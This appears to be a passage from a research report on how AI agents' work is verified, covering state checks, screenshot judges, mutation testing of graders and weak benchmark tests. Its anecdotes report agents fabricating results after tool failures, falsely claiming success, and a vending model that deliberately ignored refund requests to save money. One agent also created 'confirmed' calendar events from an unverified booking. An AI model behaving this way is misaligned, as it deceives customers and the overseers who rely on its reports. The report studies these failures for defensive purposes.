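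The program also needs access to the right records at the right time. Under the shop's rules in τ²-bench, card refunds take five to seven business days. Until then, the database can show that someone ordered the refund but not that the money arrived, and confirming the payment may require data from another company. The check should only read records, because if it responded to a missing record by ordering the refund again, a slow payment system could pay the customer twice.

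Businesses can concentrate their checks on the steps that change something. Cuadron and colleagues found that such steps made up 14% to 18% of an agent's steps. On the airline and retail desks, each extra or missing change reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and desk, while extra or missing lookups made much less difference. Their system asks the customer to confirm every change before it is made, which interrupts about one turn in six. This can prevent a wrong refund, but a customer's agreement doesn't show that the refund went through.

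Some false claims start with a tool that fails without a clear error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Fabrication depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. A one-sentence instruction on how to report a failure cut such answers by about a factor of ten. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also reduced invented answers by having a second model check the agent's answers against the tools' outputs. These measures take less work than inspecting the database, but the second model would still have missed the failure of the banking tool that accepted reports without saving them.

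Evidence from real deployments is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier experiment with a real vending business, in which the model promised refunds it never processed. In the data-leakage study, an agent with real tools claimed to see a reservation page it hadn't captured, then created two real calendar events from the unverified booking and marked them "confirmed". Anyone who later checked the calendar would have found records that seemed to support the agent's claim.

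An agent may also withhold refunds without claiming anything a program could check. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes simulated businesses run by AI models, in which Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. To catch this, a business would have to search customers' requests for any that received neither a refund nor a refusal.

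Andon Labs, the company behind that test, also runs real vending machines and relied on staff to monitor them. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the network was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. None of these accounts reports how often the agents' claims to customers were false.

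## Desktop and web agents judged from screenshots

A company can check a customer-service agent's claims against its own database. An agent that operates a whole computer, clicking through menus and typing into programs, is harder to check because each program stores its state differently. Every attempt leaves a series of screenshots, so evaluators have mostly judged from those.

Screenshots don't always show whether a task succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent opened the notification panel, saw that the switch was off, and tried to click it, but the panel closed. The next screenshot showed only the desktop, not whether the switch was now on, and the agent reported success.

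### Opening the panel again

The verifier in this study is also an agent, and it can use the same computer after the attempt ends. It found nothing decisive in the earlier screenshots. A software update notification was still on the desktop, which was suspicious, so it looked for the switch. After first opening the wrong menu, it found the switch in the notification panel, still off. It confirmed this with a few system commands and marked the attempt as failed.

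The verifier works in stages, starting with the evidence that is easiest to get. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, which leaves out the agent's reasoning because that may be wrong. If it can't decide from these, it picks out earlier screenshots. It interacts with the computer only if it still can't decide.

Cui and colleagues tested it on 361 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, and used the same model in all the verifiers they compared. The first set of labels came from the benchmark's scripts. Two people then re-examined the attempts that the scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 were successes, including one where the agent had changed Chrome's language with a command instead of through the menus. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

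| Evidence available to the verifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot (DigiRL) | 74% | 23% | 27% |
| Final screenshot and all actions, judged by sub-goal (AndroidGen) | 80% | 12% | 23% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions (FullTrajEval) | 85% | 24% | 11% |
| The recorded attempt and the computer itself (Cui and colleagues) | 93% | 11% | 5% |

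AndroidGen accepted about as few failed tasks as the new verifier, but it rejected nearly a quarter of the successful ones. FullTrajEval rejected fewer successful tasks but accepted twice as many failed ones. A judge that can't see the switch in the screenshots must risk either accepting a failure or rejecting a success. Opening the panel to check the switch can reduce both errors.

The researchers also trained a weaker agent on 6,000 synthetic tasks, using different verifiers for the reward. Its success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with their verifier and to 30.5% with the next best. As with the robot and the drawers, the agent may also have learned to produce more of the failures that its verifier passes, even though its success rate rose.

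### Reading the state of desktop programs

For many desktop tasks, a short program can read the result directly. *OpenComputer* contains 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, from spreadsheets to the 3D editor Blender, and has a separate verifier for each application. An AI agent wrote these verifiers by listing what each application stores and finding the most reliable way to read it. For a browser, this is often the debugging interface that web developers use to inspect pages. LibreOffice lets other programs read an open document through an interface called UNO. Many applications keep their settings and history in SQLite, a common database format, which a verifier can query. In other cases, the verifier parses the saved file.

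Each task has about seven checks. In one spreadsheet task, the agent must calculate sales commissions, and the checks include whether cell D2 contains an IF formula and whether the formula gives the expected rate. The reward is the share of checks that pass, but an attempt counts as a success only if they all do. Before the checks run, the testing program tries to save the agent's work in applications where this matters, so an agent that didn't save can still pass, even though a user might have lost the work.

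The researchers had human annotators judge 120 completed attempts, then compared their verdicts with those of the state-based verifiers and a model judge. The judge used the same checklist as the verifiers. It selected relevant steps, looked at their screenshots, and could ask for more. The verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 attempts and the judge on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the verifiers agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, but a single error can change the verdict on a whole task.

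In one attempt, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. The text looks about right in a screenshot, especially a small one with thin grid lines, but the workbook records what each cell contains. A sharper screenshot might reveal this mistake, but it wouldn't help with tasks in a terminal, where the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view.

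The state checks were less accurate at first. After testing each verifier on sample files, the researchers had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the verifiers' results with a model's reading of each attempt. The two differed on 159 tasks, and the researchers traced 76 of these to faults in the checks. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 within three rounds. One faulty check looked for photo tags in the wrong one of two database files and reported that correctly tagged photos had no tags.

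Repairs like this raised agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model judge agreed with 79% of the verdicts, so more than half of the final advantage over it came from the repairs. The process finds faults through disagreement, so it can't find one when the model reading the attempt makes the same mistake.

The comparison also favours state checks because the benchmark includes only tasks that programs can fully check. The researchers left out 17 tasks that required visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right two boxes.

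### Early judges of web agents

An evaluator usually can't query the database behind a public website, so judges of web agents have relied more on screenshots. In 2024, the WebVoyager benchmark introduced a judge that reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. Its developers reported that it agreed with people on 85% of 300 tasks. WebJudge, which followed in 2025, picks out the most relevant screenshots and reads the full list of actions, but ignores the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

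*AgentRewardBench* found that all its judges had a precision below 70%, and it describes some of their errors. An agent asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box put Cocoa Puffs in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim. More evidence didn't always help. A judge using GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, but 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page's structure.

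The rule-based checks that came with the tasks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but rejected many valid answers. When a user asked for the closest national park to Maine's largest city, one check required exactly "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same name in a full sentence. On the WebArena tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3% according to experts, 50.0% according to a model judge, and 25.6% according to the rules. GPT-4o also ranked below Qwen2.5-VL under the rules, although the experts ranked it higher.

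The experts' labels can also be disputed. Microsoft researchers later re-examined 30 of the attempts labelled as successes, using their own guidelines, and judged eight to be failures.

### A rubric written before the attempt

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* presents the Universal Verifier, the most accurate of the three screenshot judges it compares. One of the paper's examples is a task to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

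A model first writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, from the task alone. For this task, the agent must identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point where it needs the user's permission. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the agent's work in one step, and it chose criteria to suit what the agent had done.

The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few for each. Two screenshots from the middle of the attempt scored 9 and 10 for identifying the face wash, while the last one scored 10 for the purchase. A judge that looked only at the end of the attempt would have missed the evidence for identifying the face wash.

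Next, it scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text, then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented or mistaken claim. In this example, the agent wrote "Caron" for the brand "Cardon" and lost a point.

A final search looks for side effects, because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong. One agent only had to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also added the part to the shopping cart.

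Better rubrics account for roughly half of the improvement in kappa during development. For example, an early rubric for a task of finding a concert and songs by its performers also required ticket information and web links that nobody had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without those requirements it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

### Process and outcome scores

The Universal Verifier gives two verdicts. The *process score* measures how well the agent carried out the task under the circumstances:

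process score = points earned / points available

Only criteria that apply count towards the points earned and the points possible. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight or report that no such flight existed. It earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for finding out whether there were direct flights, and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat price criterion would not have applied, and the score would have been 9/9.

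The *outcome score* is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks it, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The difference is often large. On one set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded 63.5% of the time by process and 39.9% by outcome.

Each score has a drawback for training. An outcome reward penalises an agent for a website it couldn't enter, however well the agent worked, while a process reward can give credit for an attempt that leaves the user with nothing. Microsoft's experiments compare verdicts on finished attempts, so they don't show which score trains better agents or how reliable either remains once an agent is learning from it.

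### How far to trust the Universal Verifier's figures

The researchers compared the three judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. In the table, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates for outcome verdicts.

| Judge and model | In-house: FPR | FNR | Kappa | Browserbase: FPR | FNR | Kappa |
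|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (original) | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini (original) | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The drop from 45% to 1% is partly due to a newer model, since WebVoyager's judge falls to 10% with GPT-5.2. But the Universal Verifier still has the highest kappa on both sets when all three judges use GPT-5.2. Its main weakness is rejecting almost a third of the successes.

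Only about one in six Browserbase attempts succeeded, so the published rates imply that about 64% of the attempts the Universal Verifier passed were real successes, compared with 23% of those WebVoyager's original judge passed.

The Browserbase annotators labelled each attempt twice, first on their own and then after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the second set of labels. Against the first set, the verifier's false positive rate was 5%, but its false negative rate was 62% and its kappa was only 0.39. Of the 34 individual outcome verdicts that the annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure.

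Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One user had asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, and an annotator accepted the agent's choice until the verifier identified a cheaper one in the search results. But a detailed explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct verdict, and the experiment can't show how often this happened. For outcomes, the paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other holds only for the second labels. Before the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, their kappa was 0.57 with each other and 0.39 with the verifier.

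The in-house labels don't have this problem, but the verifier's designer used them to measure progress during development. The 1% is therefore probably optimistic.

Both groups of people also judged from recorded attempts. If a website displayed a booking confirmation but failed to store the booking, the annotators and the verifier would see the same page and probably all call it a success, which the table would count as a correct verdict. The table therefore measures how well the judges use the evidence in a recording, not how often the recording is misleading.

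### Giving the judge access to the result

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured what happens when the same model can also inspect the result. They collected 516 attempts at web searches, file and database tasks, and office tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

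F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With tools, the average F1 rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest for office tasks, where GPT-5 mini improved from 45 to 76 on PowerPoint, from 48 to 72 on Word and from 64 to 82 on Excel. If one of the two attempts at each office task succeeded, a judge that passed every attempt would score 67, which is higher than GPT-5 mini scored without tools on any of the three. On the database tasks, GPT-5 mini gained only about two points, perhaps because the text record of those attempts already contains most of the relevant results.

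Access to the state can partly make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat every model without them, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75, but GPT-5 mini with tools did not. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised DeepSeek's scores. More reasoning didn't reliably help either model.

### Knowing where to look and what to expect

A checker can read the computer's state and still approve most failed tasks. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works mainly through code and can't finish a task until a separate checker approves the result. The checker receives the user's request and read access to the computer, but none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons for thinking it has finished. If it finds a problem, the agent has up to three rounds to fix it. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder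 contained all 14, but the checker opened the calendar's storage, found eight, and returned the task to the agent.

The researchers tested the system on 108 long desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0, and 105 attempts reached the checker. In its final verdicts, the checker approved 28 of the 29 complete successes but also 68 of the 76 imperfect results, a false positive rate of 89%. Eight of its nine rejections were correct.

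This number excludes problems that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection, and an imperfect result may meet most of the requirements. Without the checker, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, so the checker seems to have helped, although the difference is only four tasks.

Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to the checker having no list of correct values. It can detect a missing or misplaced file, but to check a number, it has to work the number out from the same documents as the agent, and it often misreads them in the same way. Withholding the agent's account keeps it from swaying the checker, as happened to the judges in AgentRewardBench, but doesn't prevent these shared errors. OpenComputer's verifiers do better because they use expected values specified for each task in advance.

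A verifier also has to check the right part of the application's state. Sun and colleagues found that checks a model wrote without first examining the application had a false positive rate of 16.9% on Android tasks, slightly worse than the 15.4% of a judge using screenshots. A verifier that explored the application before writing its checks had a rate of 7.7%, though it gave no verdict in 18% of cases.

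Even a verifier with the right tools may not use them. *Interactive Reward Agent* describes a verifier that had to check whether a video player was in fullscreen mode. The verifier saw playback controls in a screenshot and failed the attempt without querying the window's size, which would have shown whether the player was fullscreen. In another case, a user wanted Chrome to warn them about dangerous websites. The verifier found the right group of settings but accepted the wrong level of protection.

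### What a verdict costs

Most of the work in a state check comes before the first verdict. OpenComputer needed an average of about 18 routines for reading or checking each application, plus testing and repairs, but a finished check is a small program. The Universal Verifier works on new web tasks without a separate program for each one, but an expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to design its roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. A coding agent that started with the code but no prompts reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day. Its changes were mostly small, and it missed the larger ideas behind the expert's biggest gains. When it started from the finished prompts, it improved on them.

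The Universal Verifier also takes a lot of computation. It makes 65 model calls to judge a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria. Most of those calls rate the screenshots, which a smaller model can do. The verifier that found the "Do Not Disturb" switch takes an average of 17 steps and looks at 12 images per verdict. Without the tools for inspecting the computer, it takes six steps and looks at five images, but its accuracy, measured against the benchmark's scripts, drops from 83.1% to 78.5%.

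Inspection also requires the final state to still exist when the verifier runs. Cui and colleagues point out that saving and restoring a whole virtual computer takes time and storage, while replaying the agent's actions may lead to a different result. Shi and colleagues kept only office tasks that ended in the same state each time they were replayed. Cui and colleagues forbid the verifier to change anything, so it can inspect the same machine several times without a restore and take a majority vote.

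A verifier can't replay a purchase on a live website without buying the item again. But with access to the user's account, it could open the order page, which is usually much quicker than making the purchase.

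## Automatic checkers tested with deliberate errors and idle agents

An automatic checker that reads a saved file has better evidence than a judge with screenshots, but it can reject only the errors that somebody wrote a check for. Confirming that a spreadsheet opens and has a "Total" column, for example, doesn't test whether the total is right. OpenComputer's developers found weak checks by comparing their results with a model's assessment of the same attempts. Giving a checker work that is known to be wrong is a more direct way to find them.

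### One wrong number in 38 documents

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at Scale AI, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers. Coding models had written 603 verifiers for office tasks. The usual way to approve a verifier is to run it on a reference answer, and all 603 gave their reference answers full marks. The researchers then took the deliverables from 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each, an error that would make the document useless in practice.

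None of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks again, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% of the score. Testing the verifiers on the reference answers couldn't have revealed this, because a program that gives every file full marks would pass that test too.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that verifiers need this kind of testing, but the faulty verifiers came from its own production process. It doesn't explain how it chose the 38 tasks or how much it changed the numbers. If the 38 were a random sample, the true share of verifiers that would fail such a document is probably below 8%.

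Scale doesn't analyse the 25 complete misses one by one, but it warns about verifiers that search for a number anywhere in a file without checking what the number refers to. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that 76 of 135 final verifiers for tasks spanning several applications referred only to values computed during the attempt. Such a verifier can confirm that a report and a spreadsheet show the same total, but it will also accept the work if the agent put the same wrong total in both. The researchers repaired these verifiers by adding expected values from a correct solution.

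### How an average hides a fatal error

The 13 small deductions came from averaging. Suppose a verifier checks 20 equally weighted items in a financial memo, one of which is the headline profit figure. A memo that gets only this figure wrong scores 19/20, or 95%. A *hard gate* is a pass/fail check that overrides the average:

score = 0 if the headline figure is wrong; otherwise, the share of items passed

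| Memo | Average of 20 items | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong headline figure, everything else right | 95% | 0% |
| Right headline figure, three formatting errors | 85% | 85% |

Without the gate, training would favour the memo with the wrong profit over the one with untidy formatting. Giving the profit figure more weight also helps, but the figure would need about 14% of the total weight to reverse the order, and the wrong memo would still score 86%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this problem as "failure score retention", the largest share of the score a response can keep after failing exactly one core requirement. In the example, this share is 95%.

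Some benchmarks already use gates. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, a submission that fails any mandatory requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all scores at least 0.40. In a manufacturing task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), instructions for a cutting machine earn points for the shape of the part only if they first pass a collision check.

A gate also makes a faulty check more harmful. Shi and colleagues criticise a task in OSWorld 2.0 where a meeting scheduled slightly off the expected time scores zero, the same as no attempt. If each of the memo's 20 checks independently rejected 2% of correct work, turning all 20 into gates would fail about a third of perfect memos (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), compared with 2% for a single gate. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, therefore uses gates only for serious errors, such as recommending lilies, which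 are toxic to cats, to a cat owner.

Shi and colleagues recommend gates for the core facts, and detailed scores to help agents learn long tasks. But a gate that sets the score to zero removes the detailed scores from the attempts that still need to improve. If every attempt at a task gets the headline figure wrong, they all receive zero, and a training method that compares each attempt with the group's average has no differences to use. A softer penalty, such as multiplying the score by 0.4 when the figure is wrong, avoids this. The memo described above would get 38% and a sloppier one less, so training could still distinguish them.

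### Judges that score the same file differently

Scale uses programs to check as many requirements as possible and leaves the rest, such as layout and reasoning, to a model. When the researchers gave their model judge three identical copies of one file, it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The program gave all three the same score.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but their verdicts can still vary when this randomness is removed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, at the setting meant to make its answers repeatable. Given the same input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40. A program can apply such a limit exactly. The checking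 program in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) accepted every numerical error up to 99% of the permitted size and rejected every one from 101%. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, as the 25 full marks show.

In another of Scale's tests, the judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge marked the chart requirements as met even though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". This is a hidden-state error, because the judge would have received the same input whether the charts were correct or not.

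The researchers then added a vision model that could read the charts, and the perfect memo's score rose to 0.98. The new judge also caught the error in a memo where a bar showed a gain instead of a loss, and gave that memo 0.35.

### An agent that does nothing

Changing one number tests whether a verifier catches a small error. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, instead tested graders with an agent that does nothing. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes checking whether a benchmark's target covers every acceptable final state, whether the grader inspects what should not have changed, and whether a trivial action could produce the target. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven, a passing grade didn't reliably mean the agent had completed the task.

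On the original τ-bench, the idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one of these tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database as it was, so the target is the starting database:

database after the correct refusal = starting database = database after doing nothing

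The grader therefore gives the idle agent full marks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, slightly less than the idle agent, because an agent that acts can do something wrong, such as granting the refund. These tasks catch unjustified refunds, but a pass doesn't show that the agent knew the rules. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the idle agent's score alongside the others so readers can take this into account.

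Another agent, which sends the customer the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks. These were the 38% that the idle agent passes and another 2% that require the agent's message to contain a particular piece of text, regardless of what else it contains.

Many of the later corrections in *τ³-Bench* came from an Amazon audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents how the grading changed in the March 2026 release. Retail tasks can now include statements about the conversation for a model to judge, although only 40 tasks contain any. Airline grading still relies on the database and required text.

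When Zhang and colleagues tested the benchmark with these corrections, doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 of the 50 airline tasks (46%), more than in the original. Some corrections may have added to the problem. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a selection of 26 tasks without known faults, leaves out tasks whose targets included cancelling flights that the rules forbid cancelling. Correcting such a target can make the unchanged database the right answer, so the idle agent passes another task. The grader could require the agent to look up the booking. The benchmark can score such actions but doesn't on these tasks.

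Idle agents can also score well on office tasks. Shi and colleagues report that a blank template or an unedited original file can score more than 80% when the scoring criteria are weak.

### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation testing*, a method from software development, covers both of these tests. A developer starts with a correct result, plants a fault in it, and runs the verifier. The verifier should reject the altered result, or *mutant*. Repeating this with many faults gives a measure of how sensitive the verifier is:

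share detected = mutants rejected / mutants that are really wrong

Developers also need to include correct results that differ from the reference, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the official graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. They removed a step from each reference solution or changed a value slightly, then ran the altered versions. For 89 tasks, the grader rejected every altered version. For 33 others, it rejected an agent that did nothing but caught an average of only 53% of the planted errors. The remaining 24 were airline tasks where the database comparison couldn't distinguish the right solution from doing nothing.

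Agents' Last Exam used a model to read the graders' code and look for task requirements that the code didn't check. Running the model's examples confirmed faults in the graders for 27 of 82 tasks. One grader for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

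Much of the effort goes into sorting the mutants that a verifier accepts, because some planted changes turn out to be harmless. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered results for Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but 15 of those were equivalent to the correct result, and a manual review of the other 29 found only 10 with real errors. Leaving out the 34 harmless changes, the tests missed 10 of 99, which is a miss rate of about 10% rather than 33%.

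Models can do some of this sorting. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), an agent classified 96 surviving mutants of mathematically verified programs. Five of them, along with some hand-written examples, exposed a weak point in how a program reported its verdict, which the developers then fixed.

The main limitation of mutation testing is that it covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) tested a set of checks that had already passed correct code and rejected faulty code. Someone who hadn't designed the test cases then specified ten new faults, and the checks caught five. The checks missed three because no test case triggered them, and two because they corrupted internal data that no check could read. Ten artificial faults are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result shows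 why someone other than the person who wrote the checks should preferably plant the faults.

Unwanted side effects are easy to overlook for the same reason. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests whether the benchmarks' own verifiers miss them by making extra changes and running the verifiers on the result. It also mentions a report that WorkArena's verifier for deleting a record would accept an agent that deleted unrelated records too. The paper doesn't measure the effect of such gaps on training, but it cites an experiment in which making half the training verifiers too permissive reduced the system's real ability by seven points.

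### Writing a verifier without seeing the answer

Mutation testing usually starts from a correct solution, which many real tasks don't have. Zhang and colleagues therefore built Veritas, which has a coding agent write a verifier from just the task description and the starting state. The agent sees neither a reference answer nor any attempt at the task. Veritas gives it three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence the verifier will receive. If the state can settle a question, the verifier must not let the conversation override it. It must leave a requirement unchecked if the evidence can't settle it.
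- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for obligations that the task description doesn't mention.
- Nine principles for writing verifiers, such as rejecting empty attempts and accepting correct work in an unexpected form.

The system then runs the new verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts an obviously wrong result, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

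In one banking task, the agent is supposed to record that it has checked the customer's identity. The researchers deleted this action from a successful attempt but kept the conversation, in which the customer gives a date of birth. Without Veritas, the same coding agent wrote a verifier that accepted the date of birth as proof of the check. Veritas's verifier looked for the record in the database and rejected the attempt because the record was missing.

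In one scientific task, an agent has to write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The task comes with a placeholder program that always returns the plate's centre. The verifier written without Veritas checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the idle agent passed. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three known points and required the program to locate each one to within three centimetres.

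The researchers measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, counting every missing verdict as wrong. They first removed tasks and attempts where their own tests had shown the official verdict was faulty. All the coding agents in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Same agent without Veritas | Best of six other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
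| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Veritas's gain over the same agent on τ²-bench is large, but its lead over the best competitor may be due to chance, since that competitor's score differed by 0.08 between two runs. Some of the airline rules also came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and without the rule library, Veritas's score on τ²-bench fell to 0.47. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

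Veritas's verifiers are too strict more often than too lenient. On Terminal-Bench they rejected the idle agent on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Strictness usually harms training less than leniency does, but a verifier that rejects every correct solution to a task makes that task useless.

The opposite risk appears when the agent can't work out the answer. One task is to identify certain positions in a protein, and Veritas's verifier checked only the format and whether each position held the right type of amino acid. Its verdict matched the official one on all seven test cases, but the six cases that should fail had a missing or damaged answer file. A well-formed answer that gave the wrong positions, but with the right type of amino acid, would have passed.

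Writing verifiers for 58 tasks in τ²-bench took 97 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 2.5 million of output, or about 1.7 million and 43,000 per task. The same agent used slightly more without Veritas. Each finished verifier is an ordinary program, so it can judge further attempts at the same task without calling the model again.

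## Code that passes its tests

The checkers in the last section read files and databases that an agent had changed. When the result is itself a program, a checker can also run it. Running the program gives better evidence than reading its code, because a reader has to predict what each line will do and may share a misconception with whoever wrote it. But tests cover only some of the program's behaviour.

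### A function that is wrong three times in 400

Suppose someone asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and an agent writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line divides the year by 4 and returns True if there is no remainder.

| Test | Correct answer | Function's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False | Pass |
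| 2024 | True | True | Pass |
| 2000 | True | True | Pass |
| 1900 | False | True | Fail |

A year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February. The test for 2000 doesn't check this rule, because the simpler rule also gives the right answer for that year. The first three tests alone don't distinguish this function from a correct one.

The calendar's pattern repeats every 400 years, and the function is wrong for three of them. If a tester picks n years at random, the chance that every test misses the fault is

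P(miss) = (397/400)ⁿ

A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for 3 years in every 400, but it can easily pass its tests. If the test years are chosen at random, it has a 98% chance of passing three tests, and it takes about 400 tests to bring that down to 5%. Someone who knows the calendar needs only one test, such as the year 1900. It would also be easy to test all 400 years of the calendar's cycle, but most programs accept far too many different inputs for that.

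### Wrong patches that pass

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, is a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The agent receives the report and the code from before the human fix, and writes a *patch*, or set of changes. The benchmark then runs project tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with *regression tests*, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see any of these tests. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that engineers reviewed in 2024.

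Developers usually wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to catch every wrong one. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of how often wrong patches pass. One manually examined 251 patches from an early agent and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The other found that 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

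Stronger tests find more errors. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. It also found that the benchmark's software sometimes misread the test output, so the recorded result could be wrong even when the tests were good.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went much further and strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests hadn't covered, then created plausible but wrong patches (a form of mutation testing) and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

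For that agent, the drop is 83 patches. If the new tests are right and the 106 patches that failed the old tests were all wrong, the old tests passed 83 of the agent's 189 wrong patches, a false positive rate of 44%. Most of the patches that passed the old tests were still correct, because the agent solved most of the tasks.

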